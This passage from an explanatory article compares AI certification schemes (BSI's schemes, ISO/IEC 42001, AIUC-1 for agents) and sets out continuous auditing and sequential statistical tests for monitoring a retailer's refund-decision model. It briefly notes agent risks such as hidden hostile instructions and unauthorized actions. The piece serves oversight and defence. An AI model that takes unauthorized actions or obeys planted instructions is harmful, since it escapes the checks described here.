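The law leaves most assessment to providers, so companies that want outside evidence usually buy it. BSI launched three schemes in October 2026. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* compares them with the older standard ISO/IEC 42001. One scheme prepares biometric systems for assessment under the AI Act, but BSI can't issue the formal certificate until a government designates it as a notified body. The other two are open to a much wider range of products.

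| Scheme | What the assessor examines | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages its AI | A certificate for the organization |
| BSI's performance assessment | The measured performance of one finished application | An independent evaluation of the results |
| BSI's risk management assessment | How a developer identifies and controls the risks of one product | A certificate, a technical report and a BSI mark |
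| AIUC-1 | The controls on an AI agent, together with technical tests | A certificate for the agent |

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could show that the retailer has a sound process for testing its models, but it wouldn't include an error rate for the policy step. The bodies that audit organizations against 42001 have to meet the requirements of another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) describes.

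BSI's performance assessment comes closest to the certificates described earlier. It resembles a test of whole runs, since it tests the finished application, including the customer's own prompts, data and guardrails, and can measure whether answers are correct and consistent with the facts. But Biometric Update mentions no required sample size, error budget or confidence level. The risk management assessment evaluates how well the developer controls risks. It follows two general frameworks, ISO/IEC 23894 and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency.

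The published descriptions of BSI's schemes and AIUC-1 don't indicate that any of them requires an error rate for each decision step or a test of how errors spread. A retailer can still commission such tests, but whichever scheme it chooses, it would have to specify the step, the kinds of error and the confidence level itself.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that insures AI agents, launched the AIUC-1 certification for agents in 2025. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, including security, reliability and accountability. It covers risks that general security audits leave out, such as hostile instructions hidden in text and unauthorized actions. Security executive Lenny Zeltser reviews it in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

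An auditor examines the vendor's policies and evidence once a year, while AIUC runs the technical tests every quarter. Schellman was the first auditor AIUC accredited, and BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role in the same audit. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists third-party tests, run at least every three months, for harmful outputs and for answers outside the agent's intended scope, as well as alerts that flag high-risk outputs for a person to review.

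Quarterly tests are better than a certificate that can run for four years, but a fault can still go undetected for up to three months. If a model update raised the policy step's error rate from 1.2% to 5% the day after a test, the retailer would make about 6,800 extra wrong decisions in the 90 days before the next one.

Zeltser's first criticism is that AIUC-1 doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which of their products to call agents, and which tools and data the audit includes. A vendor could certify a version that only answers questions and then sell one that also pays refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model versions and tools the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results.

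The second criticism concerns incentives. AIUC writes the rules, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. According to the auditor Schellman, AIUC's team also does the initial assessment for gaps in a customer's controls. The vendor chooses its own auditor, so a strict auditor may lose business. Zeltser cites the critic Zack Korman, who sees a conflict of interest at every stage. Zeltser also compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies before 2008, whose fees came from the companies they rated.

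AIUC's founders reply that they bear the losses when a certified agent fails, because their company insures it. The argument is reasonable, but its strength depends on how many certified agents AIUC insures and for how much. Suppose AIUC earned $50,000 from certifying a weak agent and would lose $200,000 if it also insured that agent. It would lose money on weak agents overall only if it insured more than a quarter of them. The argument is also weaker for errors that never lead to an insurance claim. When an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears most of the loss and may never learn that the refusal was wrong.

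### What ends a certificate?

A certified error rate applies to one configuration and one population of inputs, regardless of the expiry date printed on the certificate. Four kinds of change can make the rate out of date.

- A new model version. A newer model can be worse at a particular decision, like the reasoning model that misjudged more often than older ones which credit rules code can check.
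- An edited prompt. As with GPT-5 at Pinterest, a different prompt can reduce one kind of error and increase the other.
- A changed tool. If the courier's system starts returning the dispatch date instead of the delivery date, the policy step will wrongly refuse some claims even though its model and prompt are the same.
- A shift in inputs. Model B in the earlier comparison wrongly approved 10% of excluded claims and wrongly refused 0.2% of covered ones. If the share of excluded claims doubled from 10% to 20%, its overall error rate would rise from 1.2% to 2.2%, which is over a 2% budget.

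Recertifying after a model update can take little work if the retailer has kept its marked claims. The retailer runs the new version on the same 1,000 claims and compares the verdicts. The results might look like this.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 979 | 9 |
| Old version wrong | 6 | 6 |

The new version corrects six errors and introduces nine, so the total rises from 12 to 15. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is then 2.3%, so the retailer can't certify the new version at 2%. If the new version had corrected nine errors, the total would have stayed at 12 and it would have passed. It would still have got nine claims wrong that the old version decided correctly, so the retailer should look at what those claims have in common.

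This shortcut works only if the old claims still represent current ones and nobody used them to develop or choose the new version. Suppose the retailer tries five new prompts, each with a true error rate of 2%, and keeps any that pass. Each has about a 4% chance of passing, so if the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 18%. After choosing a prompt this way, the retailer needs fresh claims to certify it.

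### A continuous audit

A retailer also needs a way to notice unannounced changes. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes a specification for this, TS 104 008, published by the European standards organization ETSI. The specification replaces the occasional audit with a repeating cycle, which the retailer could apply to its refund pipeline.

1. The retailer collects the requirements that apply to the pipeline, from laws, contracts and its own policies, into one specification.
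2. It turns each requirement into a risk, a metric and a threshold. "Refund decisions must be accurate" could become "at most 2% of policy verdicts are wrong".
3. A trigger starts an assessment. This can be a date in the calendar or an event, such as a model update, a shift in the data or an unusual result.
4. Software collects evidence, including logs, test results, model parameters and samples of data.
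5. An assessment engine compares the evidence with the thresholds and reports whether the pipeline meets each requirement, with links to the evidence.
6. If it fails a requirement, the retailer makes a correction, and the next cycle measures whether the correction worked.

The company can judge the results itself or give an outside auditor access to the reports and evidence, sometimes through a direct software connection. A certification body can also use this evidence, so that a certificate reflects how the system behaves now. Named people are responsible for dealing with each system's risks.

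The cycle depends on automatic measurement. Software can count unreadable replies, timeouts and refusals, but it can't count wrong verdicts until reviewers have marked some claims. If the share of refusals jumps from 10% to 14%, the policy step may have become worse, or customers may be sending more claims that the policy excludes. The retailer then has good reason to have reviewers mark extra claims, but can't treat the jump as a change in the error rate.

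### Checking repeatedly without more false alarms

Frequent checks can end a certificate even when the step is within its error budget. The policy step's certificate ends if a monthly check of 300 fresh claims finds 12 or more errors. A step that errs on exactly 2% of claims is within its budget, but it has a 1.9% chance of failing any one check. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 20% over 12 months and about 50% over three years.

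A sequential test keeps the total risk of a false alarm below a fixed limit, no matter how often the retailer looks. The retailer picks the permitted error rate, 2%, and a higher rate that it wants to detect, such as 4%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after every claim that reviewers check:

- If the verdict was wrong, it multiplies the score by 0.04/0.02 = 2.
- If the verdict was right, it multiplies the score by 0.96/0.98, or about 0.98.

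The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20. To see why this works, suppose the true error rate is exactly 2%. The average multiplier is then

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1

The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and stops on reaching $20 still has $1 on average, so their chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. Ville's inequality, the general form of this result, limits the total chance of a false alarm to 5%, even if the retailer checks the score after every claim indefinitely. The chance is lower if the error rate is below 2%.

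| Errors in the first 300 claims | Score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 10.8 |
| 13 | 22 (alarm) |

If the error rate is 4% from the start, the alarm goes off after roughly 400 checked claims. It takes much longer if the step starts well and worsens later, because the score shrinks during the good period. After 1,000 claims with 12 errors, the score is about 0.000006. If the error rate then rose to 4%, the alarm would go off after roughly another 1,900 claims, which is more than six months at 300 claims a month.

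The retailer can fix this by starting a new score each month. It keeps 12 scores for a one-year certificate, counts those that haven't started as 1, and raises the alarm when their average reaches 20. An average of fair games is also a fair game, so the 5% limit still holds for the whole year. A single score has to reach about 240 to trigger the alarm alone, which takes roughly 700 claims at a 4% error rate, or a little over two months. The simple monthly check would be slightly faster, with about a 54% chance each month of detecting a 4% error rate. However, its risk of a false alarm over the year is four times as high.

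The test can easily miss a small increase in the error rate. With these settings, the score tends to fall whenever the error rate is below about 2.9%, so a step that errs on 2.5% of claims exceeds the permitted rate but would probably never set off the alarm. Choosing 3% instead of 4% as the rate to detect makes the test more sensitive to small increases but slower to react to large ones. The retailer can also keep separate scores for wrong approvals and wrong refusals, each with its own permitted rate. Raising the alarm threshold for both from 20 to 40 keeps the total risk of a false alarm at 5%.
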